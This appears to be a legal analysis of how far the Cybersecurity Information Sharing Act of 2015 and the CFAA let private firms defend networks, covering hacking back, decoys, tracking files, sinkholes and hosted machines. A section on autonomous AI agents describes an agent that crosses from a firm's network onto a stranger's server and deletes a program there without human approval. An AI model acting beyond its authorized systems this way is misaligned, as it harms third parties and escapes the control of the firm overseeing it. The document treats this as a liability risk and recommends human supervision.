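# Defensive measures by private firms under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and their reach against a rogue AI

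## What the 2015 Act changed, and what it left forbidden

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) is a United States federal law that permits private firms to monitor traffic on their own systems, run protective tools there, and share what they learn about attacks with other firms and the government. Suppose a payments company finds that a program is trying stolen passwords against its customers' accounts. The program runs on a server owned by a small design studio in another state, where an intruder installed it without the studio's knowledge. The payments company can block the server's address at its own firewall, read the incoming traffic for clues, and warn other firms. With some skill, it could also enter the studio's server and delete the program, which would stop the attack at its source. Does the 2015 Act permit it to do that?

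### The law before 2015

The main federal law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Two of its prohibitions bear on the payments company. One applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". According to the Congressional Research Service primer *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), that term covers any computer whose use affects interstate or foreign commerce, including machines abroad, and courts have read it to reach every computer connected to the internet. The studio's server plainly qualifies, and the payments company would obtain information from it by logging in and reading the list of running programs.

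The other prohibition concerns damage. It is an offense to send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization; to enter a machine without authorization and recklessly cause damage; or to enter that way and cause both damage and loss, even without recklessness. The first offense does not require logging in, so it covers a command sent from outside that crashes the server. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Read literally, this includes deleting the intruder's program, since the definition has no exception for software that is there without permission. Because the offense depends on authorization, the company would have a weak argument if it could say only that the studio would have agreed if asked.

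Neither prohibition has an exception for good motives, though the CFAA exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A first offense of unauthorized access carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage, furthered another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A first offense of intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

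The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and a court order, if the conduct involves one of five listed harms. The $5,000 loss is the most likely to apply here. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. A studio that hires an investigator to identify who entered its server can count the fee as a loss, even if the intruder meant well.

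All of this depends on what "authorization" means, which the CFAA does not define. The Supreme Court addressed the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), its first significant decision on the statute. It compared the limits on authorization to gates that are either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given area within it. Someone for whom the gate is up does not violate the CFAA by entering for a purpose the owner has forbidden, such as private use of an employer's system. In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts and policies count as gates, or only technical barriers such as passwords.

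Lower courts have since disagreed on that point. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that a public website has no gate, so a firm could copy data from one even after a letter telling it to stop. A federal district court in Utah thought a jury could find a lack of authorization where someone guessed the addresses of obviously sensitive pages, even though no password protected them.

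*Van Buren* helps the payments company only a little, because it narrowed the liability of people who already had some right to be inside a system, and the company has no right to go past the studio's login. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the company may read whatever the studio's server shows to the public, including a page that the intruder carelessly left open. Recovering the intruder's own password from captured code would not help much either, because the studio never authorized the intruder, who therefore had no permission to pass on.

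"Hacking back" means entering or damaging an attacker's systems, or systems the attacker is using, without the owner's permission. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that federal courts had not resolved whether this is legal, but that the weight of persuasive authority was against it because the provisions that prohibit the first intrusion generally prohibit the victim's counterattack as well. The Department of Justice warned victims in 2018 that entering, modifying or damaging a computer they do not own may be a federal crime whatever their motive, and may also be a crime under state and foreign law. All fifty states have their own computer misuse statutes. The lawyer Stewart Baker argued in 2012 that hacking back may not violate the CFAA, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr published a reply. The text of the CFAA favors Kerr's side because it contains no clause on self-defense,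 but the question is open, and a firm that acted on Baker's view would do so at its own risk.

Before 2015, it was somewhat uncertain whether a firm could legally read traffic even on its own network. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* explained why in March of that year. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of electronic communications in transit, with criminal penalties and civil damages. On its face, that prohibition covers a scanner that reads the body of incoming messages to find malicious code.

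Two exceptions allowed defenders to intercept some communications, but both had gaps. Interception is lawful if a party to the communication has consented. A company could claim to be a party itself, since the data was arriving at its machines, but a court might well hold that the parties are the people actually conversing. Their consent requires real notice, or circumstances that convincingly show they knew, and telling everyone on the network about a detector makes it much less useful. The other exception allows the provider of a communications service to intercept messages when doing so is a necessary part of protecting its rights or property. Several courts, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, confined this to the provider's own rights and property, so a firm had a strong argument for intercepting messages to guard its own network, but a much weaker one if it was a security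 contractor guarding someone else's.

State eavesdropping laws added to the difficulty. Nearly every state had one, and eight generally required consent from both parties to a communication. One commentator complained that this let attackers veto the inspection of their own malicious traffic. Addressing information, such as the sending machine's IP address, fell under a separate federal law, the Pen/Trap Act. The Congressional Research Service saw little legal risk under that act because its exceptions were broad.

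Sharing information raised further legal doubts. The Stored Communications Act limits what companies that offer email or storage to the public may disclose from the messages they hold. Antitrust law made some firms nervous about exchanging anything with competitors, even after the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explained in April 2014 that sharing technical threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because private parties could still sue. The report conceded that some of these worries were "more theoretical than actual", but in a survey of more than 700 security practitioners, half named possible liability as the main reason for staying out of sharing schemes.

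### How Congress made the Act

In each of the two Congresses before the one that passed the 2015 Act, the House passed an information-sharing bill on which the Senate took no action. A broader Senate bill failed two votes to end debate in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (November 2015) compares the bills that followed in 2015 and traces their progress. The House passed H.R. 1560, the Protecting Cyber Networks Act, by 307 votes to 116 on 22 April, and H.R. 1731, the National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act, by 355 to 63 the next day. It then combined the two as separate titles of one bill. The Senate's bill, S. 754, had come out of the Intelligence Committee in March. An attempt to attach it to the annual defense bill failed in June, and the Senate passed it on 27 October.

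All three bills went beyond sharing by expressly authorizing firms to monitor and defend their own systems and those of others who consented. The White House's own proposal had covered neither monitoring nor defense. The administration supported the House bills in April but asked for more safeguards on defensive measures, and it supported the Senate bill in October with similar reservations.

The Act became law on 18 December 2015 as title I of division N of Public Law 114-113, a spending act, and is codified at 6 U.S.C. 1501 and following. It is temporary, and its permissions last only while it is in force. The House had wanted a time limit and voted 313 to 110 to end H.R. 1560's provisions after seven years.

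### Three permissions

The core of the Act is a single section, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It contains three permissions:

1. A private entity may monitor its own information systems, and those of others with their authorization and written consent, together with the information on them or passing through them.
2. A private entity may operate a defensive measure (roughly, a technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, minus certain harmful kinds) on its own information systems to protect its own rights or property, and on the systems of others, with their written consent, to protect theirs.
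3. A non-Federal entity, which can be a private entity or a state, tribal or local government, may share defensive measures and cyber threat indicators with any other such entity or with the federal government, and may receive them. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of attack.

Before sharing an indicator, the firm must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that is not directly related to the threat, or use a technical tool that does so. The recipient must respect any lawful restriction the sender places on further use. Firms that exchange this material for cybersecurity purposes generally do not violate antitrust law by doing so.

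Three defined terms set the limits of all this. Since 2022, most of the definitions have been in a neighboring chapter of the U.S. Code, under *Definitions* (2024), but the Act itself still defines "private entity".

Under a definition the Act borrows from title 44 of the U.S. Code (2018), an information system is a "discrete set of information resources" organized to collect, process, keep, use or share information. These resources include equipment and personnel. The Act adds industrial control systems, so the controller on a factory pump counts, as does a payments company's database. The definition depends on how the resources are organized, regardless of who owns them. The Act addresses ownership and consent in the provisions that grant permissions.

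A cybersecurity purpose is the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that merely breach a consumer's terms of service. The payments company has a cybersecurity purpose when it scans for the password-guessing program, but it would have a hard time claiming one for an operation meant only to punish the intruder.

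A private entity is any person, private group, company or nonprofit organization, including its officers, employees and agents. The term includes a city government when it runs a utility such as a water service, but excludes foreign powers.

Each of the three permissions applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides any other law that would prohibit the conduct it covers. This is most useful for monitoring. The payments company no longer needs to ask who is a party to a message, whether its notice was good enough, or which of its customers live in a state that requires everyone's consent. It needs a cybersecurity purpose and a system that is its own or whose holder has agreed in writing. Wiley Connect's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, lists the federal and state wiretapping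 laws among the first things for firms to reconsider once the Act has lapsed.

The phrase adds much less protection against the CFAA. The CFAA prohibits acts without authorization, and a firm hardly lacks authorization on its own machines, or on those of someone who has consented in writing. The second permission therefore covers acts that seldom risked CFAA liability, and it ends at about the point where that risk begins.

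### A permission is not a prohibition

The second permission lets firms defend their own systems, but it does not forbid them to touch anyone else's. Under a clause in the U.S. Code, the permission does not authorize the use of a defensive measure beyond its terms, nor does it "limit otherwise lawful activity". The section has no penalty for a firm that acts outside its terms. Such a firm loses the benefit of the "notwithstanding" phrase, and the rest of the law determines whether its conduct is lawful.

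The 2015 Act permits the payments company to scan its own incoming traffic, and the wiretap laws do not prevent it from doing so. The company needs no permission from the Act to telephone the design studio and ask it to take the server offline, because no law forbids the call. If the company enters the server and deletes the program, the Act does not protect it from the CFAA and the state statutes, which prohibit the entry. Getting the tool from another firm does not change this. Under the Act, a firm that receives a shared defensive measure may run it on its own systems, or on others' systems with their written consent, and any other use remains subject to whatever law applies.

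If the Act lapsed, the old doubts about interception would again apply to the company's scanner, while entering the studio's server would be just as unlawful as before. To let the company in, Congress would have to write an exception into the CFAA or enact a new permission that covers other people's machines and overrides the laws that protect them. Repealing a limit in the 2015 Act would not be enough.

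## What counts as a defensive measure

The 2015 Act's permission to defend a network covers only what the Act calls a "defensive measure". The definition comes from section 102(7) of the Act and is now in section 650 of title 6, with its opening words unchanged from the U.S. Code (2020). It describes broadly what qualifies, then excludes measures that damage other people's systems or give access to them. The exclusion changed while the bill was before the Senate, and some of the harder cases depend on that change.

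### What a measure is and what it must do

A defensive measure can be any "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that a firm applies to an information system or to the information on it. A firewall is a device, and a routine for cancelling the passwords of departing staff is a procedure. A signature is a pattern, such as a distinctive run of bytes, that a scanner uses to recognize a malicious file. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's April report on the bill, gives a simple example and a complex one: a security device that limits access to a firm's computers, and software that detects unauthorized activity on the firm's system and protects against it.

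Because the list ends with "other measure", a defensive measure can take almost any form, but it has to detect, prevent or mitigate "a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability". A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or working practice that could help someone defeat a security control, so a firm can act before anyone attacks it. The payments company takes a defensive measure when it repairs a flaw in its login page that nobody has yet exploited.

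The word "suspected" makes the definition even easier to meet. The Act does not require the suspicion to be reasonable, and a threat need only be an action that "may result" in an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data. If the payments company sees a burst of failed logins from the design studio's server and cannot tell whether an intruder or a badly configured program is responsible, it may block the server at once and investigate afterwards.

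Some senators thought this definition too loose. On 20 October 2015, Senator Dianne Feinstein called up an amendment on behalf of Senator Al Franken to replace "may result" with "reasonably likely to result" (Congressional Record, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2015). The argument for the change, recorded on 26 October, was that firms should not gain broad powers to monitor users, share information and deploy defensive measures where no real threat existed (Congressional Record, 2015). More than 30 civil society organizations agreed, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the libertarian R Street, but the Act kept "may result".

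The committee meant the definition of a threat to exclude authorized activity that happens to cause trouble, and gave extensive use of bandwidth as an example. A breach of a website's terms of service can be a threat if it is also something worse, because the exception covers only actions that "solely" breach such terms. Guessing other people's passwords, for example, is a threat even though it also breaches the terms of nearly every site.

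### Effects that disqualify a measure

The U.S. Code excludes from the definition any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system, or information on a system, that belongs neither to the firm operating the measure nor to someone who has consented. The firm then loses the permission to operate the measure. It would also have trouble relying on the permission to share if it circulated a tool for wiping intruders' servers.

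"Substantially" qualifies only "harms". If the payments company deleted a single log file from the studio's server, it would destroy information there, and the text makes no exception for trivial files. Slowing the server for a minute would be a harm, though probably not a substantial one. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "unusable", and it is hard to know how a court would classify an hour-long outage.

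The exclusion also has no mental element, so a measure that wrecks a third party's database falls outside the definition whether or not the firm meant to cause the damage. But the CFAA's access and damage offenses all require some intentional act, so a firm can lose the Act's permission through a mistake that is not a crime.

A measure that falls outside the exclusion can still be unauthorized because of where the firm aims it. Suppose the payments company probes the studio's server from outside to learn which services it runs. The probe destroys nothing and may not give the company access, but it is aimed at someone else's system, so the Act does not authorize it. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), three lawyers at Crowell & Moring, write in *Cyber Offense* that reconnaissance of networks over which a firm has no authority could violate the CFAA.

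### How unauthorized access came to be excluded

The U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), as the Intelligence Committee sent it to the Senate in March 2015, excluded from its definition of a defensive measure only a measure that "destroys, renders unusable, or substantially harms" another party's system or data. The exclusion did not mention access. The committee nevertheless wrote in April that the definition did not authorize measures generally considered "offensive", such as unauthorized access to another entity's systems and running code on them. The bill's exclusion was narrower than that, because someone who enters a server, reads what is there and leaves may destroy nothing and do no substantial harm.

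In the plainest case this gap made no difference, because the March bill also authorized measures only on a firm's own systems or with written consent. A subtler measure might have passed both tests. For example, the payments company could keep a file on its own network that, once a thief copied and opened it, would quietly open a remote connection into the thief's computer. The company would have applied the file to its own system, and the connection would damage nothing. Under the March text, the company could have argued that the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" overrode the CFAA and made the connection lawful.

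The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Feinstein, revised it over the summer. In an October position paper published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business coalition credited the revision with ensuring that the use of defensive measures would not allow unauthorized access to a network. On 27 October, the day the Senate passed the bill, a senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2015) described the change as a clarification of the authority for "defensive 'hacking'". That was a fair description of the sponsors' intent, given what the committee had written in April, but the revised text was narrower than the original.

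The new phrase uses "provides", which is broader than "gains". It covers a measure that gives access to someone else's machine even if the firm never uses that access, so the file that connects back to the thief's computer does not count as a defensive measure.

The House bills did not contain these words, as the Congressional Research Service found when it set the three bills side by side in November 2015. Every version withheld permission from measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm other people's systems. They differed in what else they excluded:

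| Version | Further effects excluded |
|---|---|
| Senate bill, March 2015 | None |
| H.R. 1560, draft of March 2015 | Making a system partly unusable; starting a new action, process or procedure on it |
| H.R. 1560, as the House passed it in April 2015 | Making a system partly unusable, or wholly or partly inaccessible |
| H.R. 1731, as the House passed it in April 2015 | None |
| The 2015 Act | Providing unauthorized access |

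The March draft of H.R. 1560, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Cyber Networks Act* (2015), was in most respects the strictest of these. Its wording on starting a new process would have excluded nearly any code that a defender ran on a stranger's machine, harmful or not. It also required a measure to be "applied and limited to" systems belonging to the firm or to those who had authorized it. It was more lenient about mistakes, since its exclusion applied only to "intentional or reckless" operation.

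The Act requires a measure to be "applied to" the firm's own system but omits the words "and limited", which leaves some room for measures whose effects spread beyond that system.

### Effects that spread beyond the network

The Senate committee knew that a defensive measure on one firm's network could affect other networks. It intended the Act to permit measures on a firm's own systems that do no substantial harm elsewhere, whether or not the firm intended or foresaw any lesser harm.

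Suppose the intruder keeps moving between addresses belonging to the company that hosts the studio's server, so the payments company blocks all of that host's addresses. For an afternoon, hundreds of innocent businesses on the same host cannot reach the payments company. In the committee's view, the block is still a defensive measure, even if the payments company knew this would happen, provided the harm is not substantial. If one of those businesses were a clinic that could not process payments for a week, the clinic could argue that the harm was substantial and that the block was therefore never a defensive measure. The payments company would still have a good defense under the rest of the law, because refusing traffic is not an intrusion.

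A committee report is evidence of what the drafters meant, but it does not bind a court. This one also predates the wording on unauthorized access, which covers even minor access. The committee's tolerance for minor harm is therefore little help to a firm whose measure gives minor unauthorized access to another party's machine, even if no harm results.

### Blocking, decoys and redirection

Lawyers largely agree about measures at either end of the range. John Carlin, a former Justice Department attorney quoted in Schneier's *On Hacking Back* (2025), considers purely defensive measures lawful as long as they affect only the victim's own system or data. He thinks accessing or damaging the hacker's systems is likely unlawful without government authorization, and he calls much of what falls in between a "legal gray area". Raghavan and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb, under which legal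 risk begins outside the firm's own network.

Blocking traffic is the easiest case. When the payments company drops everything that arrives from the studio's server, it acts on its own system to prevent a threat, which the Act authorizes. The CFAA does not apply, because the company does not access anyone else's computer or send anything to it.

A honeypot is a decoy system that a firm sets up so that intruders will attack it and reveal themselves. Raghavan and colleagues describe a firm that uses one to catch fraudsters trying to trick its chief financial officer into sending them money. The firm builds a plausible website and invites the fraudsters to log in and enter their bank details. It records all the traffic they send, along with their network address, approximate location and the details their browser supplies. Raghavan and colleagues rate this as low risk. The decoy counts as a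 defensive measure under the Act because it detects a threat. Recording what arrives at the firm's own server is also monitoring, which the Act permits separately. The firm has not violated the CFAA, because the fraudsters connect to its server and it does not access their computers.

The answer changes if the decoy leaves something on the visitor's device. According to Raghavan and colleagues, a beacon that transmits from the device, or software that logs keystrokes or takes screenshots there, could violate the CFAA, the Wiretap Act and state wiretap laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would not protect a firm that used the keylogging or screenshot software, because either gives the firm access to a machine it does not own.

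Sinkholing redirects malicious traffic to a server that the defender controls. Infected computers usually find their controller by looking up a domain name. If the name leads to the defender's server instead, the computers connect to it and the controller loses contact with them. Raghavan and colleagues include sinkholing among the techniques that defenders routinely use, and rate those techniques as low risk.

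How far that holds depends on where the redirection happens. The payments company can configure its own name server to send an infected laptop in its accounts department to a harmless machine in the same office. This mitigates a threat on the company's own system, so the Act authorizes it, and it does not violate the CFAA. To redirect infected computers outside its network, the company would have to control the domain name itself. It could lawfully register a name that the attackers had let expire, and could then record the connections that reached its server. Breaking into the registrar's account system to change the domain's record would be unauthorized access.

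Infected machines that contact a lawful sinkhole are waiting for instructions, and a defender who knows the command that makes the malware delete itself may be tempted to send it. Doing so would probably disqualify the measure under the Act, because it would destroy information on strangers' computers, even though that information is malware. It would also risk committing the CFAA's damage offense, as deleting the program on the studio's server would.

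### A file that sends signals after a theft

A canary token is a digital tripwire. The firm plants a document with a tempting name, such as a list of administrator passwords, containing a link to an image on the firm's own server. When someone opens the document, their software fetches the image, and the server logs the time, the network address and some details of the device. Raghavan and colleagues consider this permissible while the document is on the firm's network. If a thief copies the document and it keeps sending signals from the thief's computer, they think the signaling could violate the CFAA.

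The firm can plausibly argue that it did not access or damage the thief's computer. It put the document on its own system, the thief took it, and the thief's software requested the image, so the firm never logged in to anything. Fetching a small image does not impair the thief's data or computer.

The opposing argument is that the firm designed the document to make a stranger's computer send information without its owner's consent. The CFAA's access offense does not require damage, and the firm did obtain information. The question is whether causing another machine to make a request counts as accessing it.

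The design of the file probably matters a good deal. A linked image relies on how the thief's software handles any document containing one. A hidden program that searches the thief's disk and sends back a list of files is the firm's own code running on someone else's machine, which the Senate committee counted as offensive. The case against the hidden program is therefore much stronger than the case against the link.

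The 2015 Act does not clearly protect the firm. It permits measures on the firm's own systems, but the document has left those systems by the time the signal arrives. The firm would have to argue that it applied the measure when it planted the document. It would also have to show that obtaining a network address and a timestamp does not amount to "unauthorized access", a phrase the Act leaves undefined.

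The House texts contained one provision that would have favored tracking files and another that might have excluded some of them, but Congress enacted neither. H.R. 1560 and H.R. 1731 both defined a cybersecurity purpose to include identifying the source of a threat, which is the purpose of a tracking file. The Act's definition mentions only protection, so the firm would have to explain how learning the thief's address helps protect its systems. It often could, because it can block the address or warn others about it. The March draft of H.R. 1560 would have excluded any measure that intentionally started a new process on someone else's system, which might have ruled out even the linked image.

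Raghavan and colleagues cite no court decision on tracking files. Carlin advises using tactics in the gray area only with government oversight or authorization, and he suggests that Congress amend both the CFAA and the 2015 Act to specify which self-defense measures are lawful.

### Acting on the attacker's server

Suppose the thief has copied the payments company's customer records to a server, and the company learns the password, logs in and deletes the records. This doesn't count as a defensive measure under the Act because the company gained unauthorized access and destroyed information on a system where it had no permission to run anything.

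The company might object that the records were its own. But the exclusion refers to information on a system "not owned by" the firm or a consenting party, and the natural reading is that ownership of the system determines whether it applies. The CFAA also prohibits the entry and has no exception for deleting data that the company used to control.

Copying the records back without deleting them is a closer case. The March 2015 exclusion would not have covered it, because copying destroys nothing and leaves the server working. The Senate's added words bring it within the Act's exclusion, because the company must first get into the server. Raghavan and colleagues class data retrieval as a high-risk technique and consider it illegal under the CFAA. The company would be in a better position if the thief had left the records on a public web page with no password. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning,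 it could then read and copy them as anyone else could. It would still have no right to delete them.

Raghavan and colleagues open with an email company that has mapped a criminal group's command servers, the machines from which the group directs infected computers, and found a flaw in the group's ransomware tools. Exploiting the flaw could send decryption keys to the victims, but the company's employees could go to prison for doing so.

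Breaking into the server to disable it would provide unauthorized access and render the server unusable, so the Act excludes it from the definition of a defensive measure, and the CFAA prohibits both the entry and the damage. Flooding the server with junk traffic until it stops responding involves no login, but it still renders the server unusable and falls under the CFAA's damage offense. Raghavan and colleagues describe exposure under the CFAA as "near certain" for such operations. They add that an attack on one virtual machine in a cloud may affect the physical computer it runs on, which other customers unwittingly share.

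Carlin's wording, "likely prohibited", is a little softer, and Stewart Baker's argument for hacking back would apply here if it applies anywhere.

### Measures that an AI agent runs by itself

Neither the definition nor the permission requires a person to approve a measure before it runs. An ordinary firewall already rejects thousands of connections automatically. Congress also knew that attacks moved quickly. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted firms to exchange threat information automatically to "counter cyber threats at machine speed". The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2015 that the useful life of such information may be only seconds or milliseconds, which leaves people little or no time to examine it before it goes out. Both were writing about sharing, but sharing at that speed has little point if the recipient must wait for someone to approve a response.

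An AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal, also fits the Act's definition of a defensive measure. The Act's definition of a private entity includes a firm's "agent", but that word means a person or company acting on the firm's behalf. Software is more naturally a "device" or "technique" that the firm operates. On that reading, the agent may do without approval whatever an employee could lawfully do under the Act. It can isolate an infected laptop, cancel stolen passwords, block addresses and, as Raghavan and colleagues suggest, create honeypots as an attack unfolds. If it works on a client's network, the client's written consent must cover the measures it chooses, including any it devises on the spot.

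The same legal limits apply to more capable tools. Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, can find and fix software vulnerabilities autonomously. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a firm could use it to find a flaw in ransomware and then clean its own computers. If the firm used the flaw to attack the criminals' command servers, it would violate the CFAA.

An AI agent may cross the boundary without anyone deciding that it should. In a scenario from Raghavan and colleagues, an attacker takes over a switch or server inside a firm's network. An agent that continuously scans the network treats the compromised device as another system to query, and runs active measures that the firm approved in advance. While the agent stays on the firm's own equipment, the legal risk is low. If it then acts against outside computers the attacker is using, the firm could face criminal and civil liability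 for unauthorized access.

At the payments company, this could happen in a few seconds. The intruder links a compromised server in the company's data center to the design studio's machine, which then appears among the systems the agent can reach. The agent finds the password-guessing program running there, classifies the machine as infected, and deletes the program. An employee who did the same thing would at least have had to decide to enter the studio's machine.

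The company cannot rely on the 2015 Act for the deletion, because the exclusion applies even if the firm did not know whose machine it was. Its position under the CFAA is less clear. The access offenses require intentional access, and the company would argue that it never intended the agent to leave the network. That defense would be fairly strong if the company had confined the agent to its own equipment and the confinement failed, but weak if the company had approved active measures against any hostile machine the agent could reach, since the agent would have done roughly what the company wanted.

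Raghavan and colleagues say that an agent's autonomy does not shield the organization that uses it from liability. Where the agent runs on a cloud service, they think the network operator and the software developer could also be liable. They cite no decision on how a court should judge intent when software has selected the target. A studio that lost files could also bring an ordinary tort claim, such as negligence, without having to prove that anyone meant to enter its server.

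Raghavan and colleagues recommend human supervision where an agent's actions could create liability, and records that let the firm explain those actions afterwards. A firm could keep most of the agent's speed by requiring approval only for targets it cannot confirm as its own or as covered by written consent. Because the attacker in this scenario has made an outside machine look like an inside one, the firm would have to confirm targets using something more reliable than their apparent place in the network, such as an inventory of devices that identify themselves with cryptographic keys.

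## Whose systems a firm may defend

The 2015 Act permits a defensive measure only on certain computers, and only to protect certain parties. Section 104(b)(1) of the Act, which is section 1503(b)(1) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, sets both limits together:

| Whose system | Consent needed | Whose rights or property the measure must protect |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | None | The firm's |
| Another non-Federal entity's | That entity's, in writing | That entity's |
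| A federal agency's | Its authorized representative's, in writing | The Federal Government's |

A firm needs no one's consent to defend its own system, but it must act to protect its own rights or property. This is usually easy to show, even when the defensive measure benefits an outsider more. If an intruder uses one of the payments company's laptops to attack a bank, the company may disconnect the laptop, because the intruder is misusing the company's property as well as threatening the bank's.

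The non-Federal entities that can consent include individuals with home computers. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2020) explains that they also include agencies of U.S. territories. The guidance, first issued in February 2016 and amended in October 2020, does not have the force of law. A county tax office, as part of a local government, can consent to a contractor's measures on its network. It cannot itself use the permission, because it is neither a private firm nor a utility.

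The federal clause allows a slightly broader purpose. A contractor may run a measure on one agency's system to protect the property of the government as a whole, so a filter on the Treasury's network could mainly benefit the Department of Energy. But consent must come from someone with authority to give it, so an email from an administrator may not be enough.

A firm may also monitor the same classes of system, but when it monitors another party's system with consent, the monitoring need not protect that party. The U.S. Senate committee's April 2015 report describes monitoring as acquiring, identifying, scanning or possessing information, which covers reading and copying files but not changing them.

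### The party that consents must be the party protected

The condition about whose property a defensive measure must protect is easy to miss. In November 2015, the Congressional Research Service summarized the bills as letting firms use defensive measures to protect their own systems and "those of other consenting entities", which could suggest that consent was enough. The departments restate the full condition when they explain why the Act does not permit hacking back.

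The consent condition suits the arrangement the Senate committee described, in which a firm defends the networks of its "customers", as a security contractor does. The customer wants the protection and so has reason to consent. The condition is harder to apply when the victim of an attack wants to act on a stranger's computer.

Suppose the intruder moves the password-guessing program from the design studio's server to a billing computer owned by the studio's host (a firm, such as a cloud provider, that owns machines on which others run software). At the payments company's request, the host agrees in writing to let the company log in and delete the program. The company mainly wants to protect its own customers' accounts. Does the Act cover the deletion?

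It probably does, because the deletion also protects the host. An intruder is using the host's computer and bandwidth, and other networks may start blocking the host's addresses. Nothing in the clause requires the measure to protect only the consenting party. Congress knew how to write such a limit, since it used "solely" when it excluded breaches of consumer terms of service from the definition of a threat. The company would have a harder case if a court looked to the deletion's main purpose. It could reduce that risk by having the letter of consent describe the harm to the host, because the clause can be read as a requirement about the purpose of the consent.

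Suppose the company wants to alter the program so that it guesses only wrong passwords, then leave it running for a month while the company tries to find out who controls it. This would protect the company's customers but leave an intruder on the host's computer, so it is hard to describe as protecting the host. The Act probably does not permit the alteration, even with the host's written consent. The company could still record what the program did that month, because recording is monitoring, and protecting any information system can be a cybersecurity purpose.

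The company could not avoid the condition by getting its tool from another firm. The Act's provision on using shared measures does not repeat the condition, but it authorizes no use beyond what the rest of the section provides.

If the company does not meet the condition, it cannot rely on the Act to override other laws, such as a state statute that the alteration might violate. The host's consent still makes the company's entry authorized under the CFAA. The simplest solution is for the company to send the host the deletion tool and let the host run it. The host would then be protecting its own property on its own system.

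### What a tenant may do

A tenant is a customer that rents computing from a host. It often rents a virtual machine, which is one of several simulated computers running on the same physical hardware. The tenant holds the administrator's password and can install any software or delete any file. The host owns the hardware and can pause, disconnect or erase the virtual machine from outside.

The Act does not mention renting, and its wording leaves some doubt about who may defend a rented machine. The permission covers an information system "of" the firm, but the U.S. Code's definition of a defensive measure excludes measures that have certain harmful effects on a system "not owned by" the firm or a consenting party. If the payments company finds malware on the rented virtual machine that runs its login service, it must satisfy both provisions before it can rely on the Act to delete the malware.

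The permission is the easier of the two to interpret. In ordinary English, an office that a law firm rents is still the office of that law firm. Courts generally presume that Congress means different things when it uses different words in the same statute, so "of" should not simply mean "owned by". The definition of an information system also supports including rented systems, because it does not depend on ownership. An ownership rule would deny the permission to every firm that runs its business on rented machines, and nothing in the committee's report suggests that Congress wanted that.

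The exclusion is harder to avoid, because deleting the malware destroys information stored on hardware that belongs to the host. The company could argue that the relevant system is the virtual machine, whose software and data it controls and largely owns. It could also rely on the host's consent. A host that rents out a machine with full administrator rights has surely agreed that the tenant may delete files on it. The consent does not have to be in writing, so the rental agreement need not mention deleting malware.

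The Senate committee's report described the exclusion as covering systems "not belonging to" the firm, which is slightly more favorable to tenants than the Act's "not owned by". But the report described an earlier version of the bill, and a court would start from the enacted words. The departments' examples of defensive measures, such as a firewall rule or a signature for detecting fraudulent email, do not involve rented machines. The better reading is that a tenant may clean its own virtual machine, though the text does not settle the point.

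However a court reads these words, the tenant's authority covers only its own virtual machine. If the malware escapes into the software that runs the physical computer, or into another tenant's virtual machine on the same hardware, the payments company cannot follow it without further consent. A firm that has only an account on an online service, such as bookkeeping software, has less to defend. It can cancel its employees' passwords, but the servers belong to the provider.

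### What a host may do

The host clearly has authority over its own hardware and network. To protect its property, it may filter traffic, repair its management software and remove an intruder from its computers. It may also read traffic that passes through its network. *Legal Analysis of OmniCISA Reinforces Cause for Concern*, an emptywheel blog post on the newly enacted law, reports that Orin Kerr concluded a provider could monitor both its network and the traffic on it for a cybersecurity purpose, or have a third party do so.

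It is less clear what the host may do to a tenant's virtual machine. Suppose an intruder has taken over the payments company's virtual machine and is using it to attack others, and the host wants to erase it. If the relevant system is the physical computer, the host owns it, and the exclusion does not apply. The host could then destroy the tenant's legitimate database along with the malware and still be operating a defensive measure, because the exclusion depends on who owns the system, not who owns the files.

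The alternative is to treat the virtual machine as the tenant's system, so that the host needs the tenant's written consent to change anything inside it. The committee's report supports this view because it distinguishes a firm's own networks from its customers' networks and requires consent for the customers' networks. The explanatory statement on the final Act, published by the House Intelligence Committee, also supports it. The statement repeats the Senate committee's view that unauthorized access to another entity's systems, or running code on them, is "offensive". A host that logs in to a tenant's virtual machine and runs a cleaning tool without permission comes close to that description.

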